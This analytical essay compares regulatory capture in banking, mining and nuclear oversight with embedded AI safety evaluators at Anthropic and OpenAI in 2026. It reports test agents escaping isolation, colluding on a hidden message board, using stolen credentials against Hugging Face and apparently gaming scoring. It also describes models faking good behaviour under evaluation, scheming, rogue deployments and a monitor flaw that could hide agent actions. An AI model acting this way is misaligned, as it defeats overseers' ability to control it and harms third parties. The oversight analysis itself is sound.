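The measures in the middle of the table also have a less obvious drawback. In *Tripartism*, an article on regulatory theory, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argue that the conditions that let a regulator and a firm learn to cooperate often also let capture develop. Rotating staff, limiting their discretion and giving an agency several industries to oversee all work against capture, but they also make cooperation harder. Ayres and Braithwaite propose empowering public interest groups as a third party to the relationship. The argument is theoretical, and a firm might reasonably object to letting such a group see trade secrets or security arrangements. Still, the idea has some appeal because an outsider can watch the relationship without breaking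 it up.

### Moving inspectors on

A limit on how long an overseer can stay at one site is meant to move them before friendships affect their judgement. The evidence suggests that familiarity matters, but not very much.

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 audits of nearly 6,000 factories in 66 countries. The audits, all carried out by one large auditing company, checked whether suppliers met the labour standards of their multinational buyers. The researchers compared audits of the same factory at different times and controlled for the number of earlier audits, since successive audits tend to find fewer violations. Teams that included someone who had audited the factory before reported 4 per cent fewer violations, or 6.2 where the average was 6.5. The company assigned auditors by language, availability and the need for a qualified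 team leader, so it probably was not sending friendly auditors back on purpose.

Short and colleagues offer two explanations. Returning auditors may have grown comfortable with the managers, which would be capture. Or they may look again at the problems they noticed last time and overlook new ones, which is a limit on attention and could happen even to an inspector who could never be corrupted. Rotation would help in both cases. But the study had no equivalent of Gujarat's re-checks, so it cannot show which team was nearer the truth, and a returning auditor may sometimes know that an apparent violation is not one.

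Training had a larger effect than familiarity. Each extra course in auditing skills taken by a team's best-trained member went with 0.14 more reported violations, so a team whose best-trained member had taken seven more courses would report about one more violation per audit. Reported violations also rose with the auditors' years in the job, but each additional year added less. A manager who wants more findings should therefore keep experienced auditors, train them well and send them to different factories. Graduate degrees made no clear difference. Mixed teams reported 7 per cent more violations than all-male teams, and all-female teams reported 6 per cent more.

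When the supplier or its agent paid for the audit, the team reported 8 per cent fewer violations. The effect is in the same direction as in Gujarat, but much smaller. One reason may be that the buyer nearly always decided who would pay, so the supplier usually had little say in the arrangement. Choosing the auditor may give a firm more power than paying for the audit.

For the NRC, the time lost to rotation is easier to calculate than the benefit. GAO found that a resident inspector needs one to two years to learn a plant, which is a third to two-thirds of a full posting under a three-year limit and a seventh to two-sevenths under the present seven-year limit. But few residents seem to have stayed long enough for the limit to matter, since the average posting in 1997 was far below the five years then allowed. Most evidently left for other reasons, so the limit can have done little to protect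 the typical inspector's objectivity. It may still have prevented a few very long postings, which are the most likely to lead to capture.

Turnover also causes agencies to lose knowledge, which limits on postings don't account for. MSHA lost its knowledge of the methane inrush at Upper Big Branch after the managers who knew about it left. An agency that rotates its inspectors has to write down what they know and make sure their successors read it.

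### Two regulators for the same bank

Another option is to keep the overseers but have two sets of them take turns. American banks with a state charter already work this way. State and federal examiners alternate on a fixed cycle of 12 or 18 months, which Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used as a natural experiment. The bank stays the same and the schedule is set by law, so a consistent difference between the two sets of ratings must come from the examiners. The main sample covered banks with less than $10 billion in assets that were in fair condition or better, between 1996 and 2010, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*

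Agarwal and colleagues found that when federal and state examiners took turns examining banks, the federal examiners downgraded them about twice as often. Banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital during the federal turn, which suggests that stricter examiners changed the banks' behavior as well as their ratings. The more lenient the state examiners were towards a bank, relative to the federal ones, the more likely it was to fall into severe distress later, so the federal examiners do not appear to have been too strict.

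It is less clear that the states were captured. In an early draft, Agarwal and colleagues attributed some of the variation between states to capture by the industry. In the 2013 version, they traced the leniency to the states' concern for their local economies and to differences in staff and money, and found no support for corruption as an explanation, including the prospect of jobs in banking. A state official who is lenient with a bank because the town needs its loans is acting for the town, even though the bank benefits. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, this would count as capture only if the banks had worked to produce that concern.

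Alternating agencies preserves knowledge of a bank better than rotating individuals does, because both agencies keep returning to it. Alternation also exposes leniency that neither agency could have detected in its own ratings. But the bank faces two standards, and a lenient turn can delay a correction by a year or more. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that the inconsistency itself may make regulation less effective.

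### Restricting the revolving door

The two forms of revolving-door rule are recusal, which keeps officials out of matters that affect their past or prospective employers, and cooling-off periods, which make departing officials wait before joining firms they have overseen. The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004, for example, bars senior bank examiners from working for a bank for a year after leaving their agency if they examined that bank for two or more of their last twelve months on the job.

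Recusal would have dealt with the MMS inspector who checked four of his future employer's platforms while negotiating his salary. Cooling-off periods leave larger gaps. A ban on working for the regional bank he had examined would not have stopped Rohit Bansal from joining Goldman, which was advising that bank. In *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, DeChiara and Schwarz (2023) point out that job prospects can influence examiners without the explicit agreement that a bribe requires and a whistleblower can report, because examiners can see whom firms have hired in the past. Closing the revolving door would remove that temptation, but they warn that it creates other inefficiencies.

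Whether officials behave this way is disputed. The most direct evidence comes from *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (1992), Makkai and Braithwaite's study of Australian nursing-home inspectors. It found that capture consisted of three distinct attitudes: identifying with the industry, sympathising with homes' difficulties in meeting the standards, and not being tough. Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to be less tough. Hopes of a future job in the industry predicted the other two attitudes, but past jobs there did not.

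But neither these attitudes nor the inspectors' careers explained much about how tough their enforcement was. Inspectors who sympathised with nursing homes cited them about as strictly as other inspectors did. This is a reason to be cautious about evidence of attitude, including the e-mail in which a Louisiana inspector said he would not write up his good friends. Makkai and Braithwaite concluded that capture depends on an inspector's situation and not on a fixed trait that his career gives him, and they called restrictions on hiring from or into the industry a flawed policy.

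The data do not fully support the policy conclusion. A nursing home probably cannot offer an inspector nearly as large a pay rise as an investment bank can offer an examiner. The same study found that tougher inspectors were more likely to leave the agency, so an inspectorate could grow more lenient over the years even if no individual inspector did. A cooling-off period would not prevent this, and it might make things worse if it discouraged strict people from joining.

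Studies of banking and other industries also suggest that the revolving door has benefits. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, traced the careers of state and federal banking regulators through a large sample of published CVs. More regulators left for private jobs during booms, and agencies had increasing trouble keeping staff. Staff also moved more often in both directions when enforcement was intense. This fits better with the idea that strict enforcement makes a regulator's experience more valuable to banks, which would give examiners a reason to master the rules, than with the idea that banks reward leniency. If banks were rewarding leniency, more people would be expected to leave when enforcement was weak. The study tracks job moves, though, so it doesn't show what any individual examiner did in the hope of a job.

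People who move from industry to a regulator bring knowledge that agencies like MMS badly needed. They may favour the firm they came from, but McCombs School of Business' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* reports that this favouritism fades over time. If so, recusing them from matters involving their former employer for the first few years would remove most of the danger and keep most of the expertise. A ban on hiring from the industry would lose far more of that expertise.

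### Second opinions and ways to dissent

Regulators also try to stop one inspector or one manager from deciding alone. Short and colleagues cite earlier research in which larger teams of government inspectors were stricter. In their own data, larger teams also reported more violations, but the company sent larger teams to larger factories, so that is weak evidence by itself.

Reviews across firms also show examiners what is normal, which they cannot learn from a single firm. Carmen Segarra could judge Goldman's conflict-of-interest policy partly because examiners knew Morgan Stanley's. But her case also shows the limits of such reviews. The committee that overruled her was less exposed to Goldman's influence than the staff stationed there, but it knew less about the firm and depended on what others chose to send it.

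A separate channel for dissent can solve that last problem with almost no loss of expertise, because it lets an overseer send evidence past a superior who disagrees. Anecdotal evidence from the cases suggests that people often do not use such channels. The miners at Upper Big Branch had stopped using MSHA's complaint line for fear of losing their jobs. People who use a channel probably need some protection against dismissal, and Segarra's lawsuit showed how narrow that protection can be.

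Inspectors general work independently of their agency's managers, and their reports supply much of the evidence on the cases at the NRC, the SEC and MMS. Inspectors general are good at finding gifts and job negotiations, which leave records, but worse at establishing why officials made a particular decision, such as why the NRC let Davis-Besse keep running.

Inspectors general also nearly always arrive late. Kotz began work only after Madoff had confessed. Their investigations may still deter others, as one MMS supervisor's dismissal apparently deterred inspectors in Louisiana. Kotz's most useful result was arguably that he found no corruption, which let him recommend training and outside checks rather than the remedies bribery would have called for.

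### Surprise visits and firms that adapt

Unannounced visits are mainly a remedy for evasion, since they leave a firm less time to hide things. They do nothing about an inspector who is inclined to be lenient. In the data that Short and colleagues analysed, unannounced audits found about 0.2 more violations than audits announced several weeks ahead, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some violations, such as a missing fire exit, may be too expensive to fix in a few weeks. Firms may also get warning of an unannounced visit. At Upper Big Branch the law forbade any notice, but a guard at the gate gave it anyway.

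A firm that cannot prevent inspection visits can learn their pattern. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022), in *Slippery Fish*, tested this in Chile with vendors who sold fish illegally. They randomised how predictable and how frequent government monitors' visits were, and sent mystery shoppers every day to check whether the illegal fish was still on sale. These checks did not rely on the monitors, so the researchers could detect cheating that the monitors missed.

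Visits on a predictable schedule reduced illegal sales less than unpredictable visits did. Frequent visits were also less effective than infrequent ones, because vendors who met monitors often learned faster how to exploit loopholes and avoid fines. The researchers recorded the defences vendors adopted and found that these spread over time, as one would expect if the vendors were learning.

The Chilean result is a warning for embedded oversight, where monitoring is about as frequent as it can be. Inspectors were at the Upper Big Branch mine nearly full time, and the mine developed a routine for warning its crews about them. A resident inspector has advantages over someone who checks a market stall, since he can enter any part of the plant without an appointment and also learns from repetition. But the Chilean result suggests that he should vary his rounds, and that a regulator should sometimes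 send people whose habits the plant does not know. Unlike rotation, an irregular schedule does not sacrifice expertise, so it has fewer drawbacks than many other measures.

The researchers also tested an information campaign aimed at consumers, which required no visits to vendors. In an earlier version of the study, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak reported that it achieved two-thirds of the gains of the best monitoring scheme and was almost as cost-effective. The government chose to expand the campaign, which was easier to run. The approach does not transfer directly to reactors or mines, because customers can refuse to buy an illegal fish but cannot see inside a hazardous plant. Workers at the plant are best placed to take on the customers' role there.

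## METR inside Anthropic, 2026

In October 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, gave desks and laptops to six employees of METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of AI. They are embedded evaluators, outside researchers who assess an AI company's models and safety practices from inside it. They can read much of what Anthropic's own risk staff can read and can publish their conclusions without Anthropic's permission. But Anthropic chose them, and they have no legal authority.

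METR had worked with AI companies for years before this, but the new terms give it better access and more freedom to publish. It still depends on Anthropic's goodwill and can't make the company act on a finding.

### The limits of testing finished models

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit based in Berkeley, California. It began as part of another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and became independent in December 2023. METR mainly studies how much AI models can do without human help and how much they could speed up AI research. It works with AI companies and Britain's AI Security Institute, and advises the European AI Office.

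METR's first evaluations, of GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023, had obvious gaps. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes the Alignment Research Center's warning that it could not reliably judge GPT-4's riskier abilities without testing the version OpenAI released and training the model further itself. METR later described its work with the companies as informal and said they had not yet formally committed to giving it access.

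Testing a model just before release also misses part of the danger, because developers use new models internally first and a model could do damage during that time. METR argued in January 2025 that pre-release tests were therefore not an adequate way to manage the risk. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR learned that Anthropic had finished training three models between July and October 2026 that were still unreleased in November, so an evaluator who saw only released models would have missed them.

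Tests are also losing some of their value because of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026), which studies deception by AI models, warned in May that a model capable of both deception and evaluation awareness could behave well in tests and differently afterwards. It concluded that evaluators need deeper access, including to the model's internal workings.

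In September Apollo Research argued that outsiders should assess training runs as well. Its concern was scheming, in which a model hides its real aims from its developers while pursuing them. Apollo conceded that a developer knows far more about its own training runs than an outsider could. But it argued that understanding how scheming emerges takes different skills from building models, and that an outside group can develop those skills once and use them at several companies. Such a group can also study sensitive material and publish only its conclusion, making the developer's claims more credible without revealing secrets.

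Apollo does these evaluations, so it has a stake in the argument. It also acknowledged that the arrangement works only if outside assessment becomes the norm. The harder problem is that readers who see only the conclusion have to trust the evaluator, as METR's later work at Anthropic illustrates.

### The pilot with four companies

METR announced in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that it would assess each AI company as a whole rather than one model at a time. It tried this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between February 16 and March 16, 2026.

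Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write before they answer. Each also shared non-public information about what those models could do, how staff used and monitored AI inside the company, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then approved what non-public information METR could disclose. METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* in May 2026.

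METR examined whether AI agents working inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It judged that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it hard to shut down. It expected that to change substantially within months.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considered a real improvement, since some earlier agreements had required it to submit evaluations for approval. But METR also listed several ways in which the pilot fell short of robust accountability:

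- Any company could leave, for any reason and without public notice, until it had approved the information about itself.
- Companies could redact or anonymise their non-public information, and METR marked a redaction only if it thought it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.
- METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment.
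- It avoided inviting comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

METR said that it relies on good working relationships with the companies and that this had influenced the design of the pilot and its own smaller judgements, such as which redactions to contest.

The silent exit is probably the worst of these. A company with alarming results would have had the most reason to leave, and readers of the report can't know whether a fifth company did. The omitted claims are less serious because METR says they were weak or marginal, although only METR judged that. The pressure METR described resembles the relationships Kwak worried about, where people avoid disappointing someone they will meet again. One reader commented under METR's summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." Most overseers in the older cases did not admit to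 such pressure until an investigator asked them.

A METR researcher also spent three weeks inside Anthropic that spring testing its monitoring of its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities.

### An inadequate argument for a correct conclusion

METR publicly criticised Anthropic during the pilot or just after it. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report in May and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion.

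Much of the argument rested on a survey about use of the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because the sample was small, the questions coarse and the framing poor, and METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". A more basic objection was that Anthropic had considered only full automation of research, although AI might speed up research dangerously well before that.

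METR wrote that if it had only the evidence in the report, it would probably disagree that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because its own evaluations since the model's release had indicated that the model could not do research independently in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model doing so.

METR interpreted the evidence better than the SEC's staff did with Madoff, because it separated Anthropic's conclusion from the company's evidence and looked for evidence elsewhere. Access to non-public information also helped. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), it could draw on material from an earlier review, including five passages that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of another report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR also issued a second version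 of its review to reflect changes it expected Anthropic to make to the published report.

### Amodei's pledge and the bargaining over publication

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly. As the first step in his plan, he promised to bring evaluators inside Anthropic. OpenAI made a similar promise.

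The negotiations that followed were mainly about what evaluators could publish. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* cited an earlier Reuters report that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication because they feared it could leak trade secrets. Protecting secrets can conflict with explaining risks, since the facts a company considers most valuable may be the ones an evaluator needs to disclose. An unnamed source told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open in the talks.

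On October 14 METR published its own proposal, asking developers to allow timely publication and private interviews with staff, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its terms the next day.

### The terms of October 15

The six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. It withholds customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture.

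Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents or practices. It can require redactions, but only in narrow categories that it defined beforehand. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so in public without revealing what Anthropic removed. Other evaluators get less, because Anthropic is developing three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval |
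| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic may redact and the evaluator may object publicly |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Much the same as the second tier |

METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the first tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Reuters also reported talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

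Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* gives the fullest account of Anthropic's reasons. The company wants to narrow the gap between what it and its evaluators know about its models, without publishing details that could help criminals or competitors. It set four requirements for evaluators: specialist knowledge, including of how tests can fail when a model only pretends to share its developers' aims; independence, with no stake in Anthropic and no financial or operational dependence on it; access that includes training and safeguards; and freedom to publish.

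Anthropic also compared the evaluators to bank examiners. A large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators put examiners inside to catch dangerous behaviour in time. Anthropic acknowledged that the comparison is imperfect. Goldman Sachs did not choose its examiners, and the law required it to answer their questions. But METR can publish what it finds, whereas Carmen Segarra had to break confidentiality rules to make her dispute with the New York Fed public. If one of METR's six evaluators found something that colleagues wanted to drop, the ability to publish would still help only if METR stood by the finding.

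### Who chooses the evaluators and who pays them

In Gujarat, plants chose and paid their own pollution auditors, and the auditors reported false readings. METR avoids the payment half of this problem because it is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its assessments. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. That funding puts it in a good position to walk away from a bad agreement.

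METR takes no fee from the companies, but it does accept access and tokens, which are credits for using their models. It uses the tokens for its research and engineering as well as for evaluations, and without them it would have to pay for much of that work. This seems a minor conflict of interest next to METR's need for access, which no donor can supply. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR would lose the main thing that makes its assessments better than an outsider's.

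The company still picks the evaluator, which is the other half of the Gujarat problem. Experts told Reuters that this made them doubt evaluators' independence. SecureBio is the clearest example. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and stronger publication rights after SecureBio finishes its review, so the company under review will decide whether its reviewer gets them. This may not change what SecureBio writes, but a harsh review is riskier for it than a gentle one.

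Faculty, which belongs to the consulting company Accenture, is a more difficult case. Anthropic is working with it on model evaluations, adversarial testing and checks on whether models behave as intended. Unlike METR, Faculty charges clients for its work. Accenture and Anthropic also announced a commercial partnership in December 2025 to help large companies adopt Claude, so Faculty's owner benefits when Claude sells. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own requirement that evaluators not depend on it financially. Faculty's engineers may still find faults that Anthropic wants to fix, but the company's approval shouldn't count as independent verification.

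METR's staff also know that Anthropic can compare evaluators. When it next chooses one, it may prefer an evaluator that is easy to work with over one that contests every redaction. The random assignment that Duflo and colleagues used in Gujarat would prevent this, though few organisations have METR's expertise, perhaps too few to assign at random.

### What six people can see

METR's access is far better than that of the SEC's examiners, who dealt mostly with Madoff himself. The six can search Anthropic's systems on their own and talk to many employees. An employee worried about a risk can tell one of them in the office, whereas the miners at Upper Big Branch had only a telephone line and feared for their jobs. This advantage depends on whether employees can speak privately, which is why METR's request for private interviews matters.

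Each of the three withheld categories leaves a gap. Without customer data, METR can't check for itself how people misuse Claude. Legal privilege protects a company's communications with its lawyers, so if Anthropic asked lawyers to investigate an incident, METR might not be able to see their findings. General Motors also cited privilege to explain its late answers about ignition switches. Anthropic withholds the architecture because METR's staff may also work with other AI companies and could accidentally reveal something, though it says it will generally try to share details when the need is strong enough. The fear of leaks has some basis, since METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and later probed its public systems, although it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

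Anthropic also requires the team to work in isolation. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it makes it harder for evaluators to take what they learn at one company to the next, which is one of the best reasons for using an outside group. Apollo's case depended on that kind of learning, and Segarra could judge Goldman's policy partly because examiners had seen Morgan Stanley's.

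The workload is another concern. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He pointed out that large banks have teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of examined process. Six researchers with an employee's access also receive an employee's volume of documents, and they would spend most of their time keeping up. Krell called the arrangement a pilot and said the test would be whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models become more capable. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was much more positive and hoped that other developers would follow.

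Krell is right about the numbers, but six people don't have to audit everything. The NRC never expected its resident inspectors to see more than a sample. The danger is that the six may choose the wrong sample. At Davis-Besse in 2001, a team picked its cases from abbreviated descriptions and passed over the entry about boric acid on the reactor head. METR's six will have the same trouble unless Anthropic's employees tell them where to look, which again makes them depend on the company's staff.

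### What METR has published

On November 23, 2026, METR's list of publications contained nothing that it attributed to the six embedded evaluators, who had been at Anthropic for about five weeks. METR's other assessments that year that covered Anthropic, apart from the testing of the company's monitoring, were these:

| Published in 2026 | Subject | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| March 12 | Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Review of the company's argument |
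| May 8 | Automated research, in the February risk report | Review of the company's argument |
| May 19 | Rogue deployments at four companies | The pilot |
| September 22 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Evaluation before release |
| October 20 | Misalignment in high-stakes settings, in the August risk report | Review of the company's argument |
| November 5 | Automated research, in the August risk report | Review of the company's argument |
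| November 5 | The speed of progress at Anthropic | Eleven weeks of access to internal data |

The October review followed the same pattern as the May review. The blogger thezvi summarised it in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* as questioning Anthropic's methods but affirming that the risk was low.

The two documents of November 5 went further, covering METR's study from August 12 to October 29 of how fast Anthropic was improving its models and how much of that speed came from AI. METR saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, and internal surveys. It also held about 15 interviews, though the agreed scope excluded particularly sensitive topics. Two of the Anthropic researchers who knew the subject best met frequently with METR's team.

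METR found that Anthropic's score on an index of benchmark results had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Taking other evidence into account, METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, but stressed that this share was uncertain.

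Anthropic had published lower figures than METR's 1.9. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported from the August risk report that AI had made the company's research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. In September the company estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and in its document on a later model, Haiku 5.5, it estimated 1.7. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released.

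Anthropic's August claim and METR's estimate aren't as far apart as they look, because they make different comparisons. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one. AI would then be multiplying it by

2.0 ÷ 1.2 = about 1.7

which is still less than double. But METR had read a private version of the August report as well as the public one, and judged that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring," as Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reported. Only someone with inside access could have made that comparison.

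In informal polls, staff using Anthropic's newest internal model said they were about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. METR also cautioned that the benchmark index may exaggerate real progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that the earlier growth rate may have been unusually low. METR's team disagreed about some of the results, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

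### Redactions and the power to act

Under the agreement for the November assessment, which was separate from the embedded team's, Anthropic could redact anything non-public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the missing material. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, including its analysis of what might slow further progress. METR acknowledged that the public therefore had to rely on METR's judgement more than was ideal.

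Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced. "We redacted a lot," he wrote, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, worsening the risk that METR was worried about. The second reason is a good one, but it is also convenient for Anthropic, since withholding the details protects the company's lead over its competitors. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, so it had reasons to care about what investors read, though news of faster progress might have pleased them.

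The embedded team's narrower redaction categories may not make much difference. Anthropic regards details of training and computing power as trade secrets, and those were the subjects of the November report. METR's six could object to a redaction, but readers would have to decide whom to believe without seeing the text. Public objections would still be useful if METR made them rarely, because an objection from an evaluator the company had praised would embarrass it.

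It is less clear what happens when METR finds something that Anthropic should act on. METR can tell the company's managers or the public, but it can't order anyone to delay a model. It could perhaps also tell Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the company's directors. The Trust can request an outside review of the company's risk reports, but thezvi (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August report.

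Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable models, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research. Soon after the November findings, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of the policy and her colleagues' report, Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already. Anthropic decides whether it has, and McCandlish, who defended the redactions, is also the officer responsible for the policy. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised that the company would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against the policy.

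## OpenAI's dismissals and its embedded assessments, 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators. It then dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had been the technical contact for outside investigators that summer. The agreements it announced in November gave outside assessors much narrower access than Anthropic had given METR.

### The Hugging Face investigation

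In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its AI agents' ability to carry out cyberattacks when a large group of them escaped the test environment. They used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and looked for information they needed for their task, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. METR reported in late August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought they had mainly been trying to work out how the test was scored.

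METR's account came from six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR, study the agents' behaviour there. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they at first had only two days on site. OpenAI then invited them back twice.

Even if all three had been there every day and only read, each would have had to get through nearly 3,900 messages and files a day. METR acknowledged in its report that it "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", whose judgement and reliability were much worse than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote afterwards that these agents' work was often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details. He added that researchers had no good methods for working out what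 a large group of agents was doing and why.

The investigators had access, but they had too little time and no reliable way to interpret what they found. The NRC's inspectors at Davis-Besse had a similar weakness, since they had the evidence but misread it. But METR told its readers how far to trust the analysis, which the inspectors could not have done because they did not know they were wrong.

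### A second exercise, on monitoring

From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood also each had one researcher test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had them accompanied on site and gave them devices that never left the premises.

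METR and Redwood found several vulnerabilities, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all those that affected the safeguards it was using, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and a broad summary was published on October 22. OpenAI could remove sensitive material from the summary, and the researchers had agreed not to disclose what it removed or that it had removed anything.

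These terms were still looser than those METR had accepted a few weeks earlier. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's June post evaluating the model GPT-5.6 Sol before METR could publish it. METR said so in a note at the top of the post (METR, 2026).

### Altman's pledge

On September 12 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to Anthropic's promise by pledging that OpenAI would do the same. He said independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's systems. The pledge was a public statement, not a contract, and it did not define "employee-like".

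Ten days later OpenAI published four areas it wanted outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. One principle was that a company should have time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay is reasonable for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but when the finding is that a company has broken its own rules, it mainly protects the company.

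### The dismissal of three safety researchers

On October 1 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three employees. It told the news agency AFP that they had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. According to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*, the alleged violations included work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models.

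The three were Jasmine Wang, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak. Wang and Balesni worked on alignment, the effort to make models act as people intend, and Korbak was on the safety team. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* reports that Korbak had publicly described himself as OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation.

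Two of them linked their dismissals to their dealings with outsiders. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had cited the way he communicated with METR, without giving details, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that people can monitor what AI models are doing. An open letter by the three said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed OpenAI had dismissed them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

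OpenAI's research leaders replied on October 9 in a statement that Financial Express reproduced in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said an internal investigation had found a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They also said that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for doing so. They agreed with the letter that the industry should keep its models monitorable.

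Much of this is compatible, since OpenAI may have dismissed Korbak for breaking a rule on sensitive information by telling METR something. The disagreement would then be over whether his job allowed him to share it. Outsiders can't judge that because OpenAI has not said what the information was or who received it. They also can't check the company's claim of a more serious breach.

Some evidence supports OpenAI's claim that it did not punish the three for their opinions, since they had openly criticised the company or its industry for weeks. On September 10 Balesni wrote that he worked at OpenAI and thought AI was more than 10 per cent likely to kill everyone. The next day Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. But neither post shared inside information with an evaluator, so OpenAI's tolerance of the posts is weak evidence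 of how it treats contact with METR.

The dispute matters for embedded assessment whichever side is right. The researchers warned in their letter that the dismissals, and the way OpenAI had talked about them, discouraged staff from speaking freely. An employee who is unsure what he may tell an assessor now knows that a colleague whose job was to talk to assessors was dismissed, and that the colleague says those conversations were the reason, so the safest response is to say less. Segarra's dismissal from the New York Fed raised a similar question about motive, but she had recordings of her managers, while the public so far has only the two sides' statements about the OpenAI dismissals.

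### Four agreements

On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It said they would get some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved copies of models from different stages of training (checkpoints). Each organization's access depends on its task.

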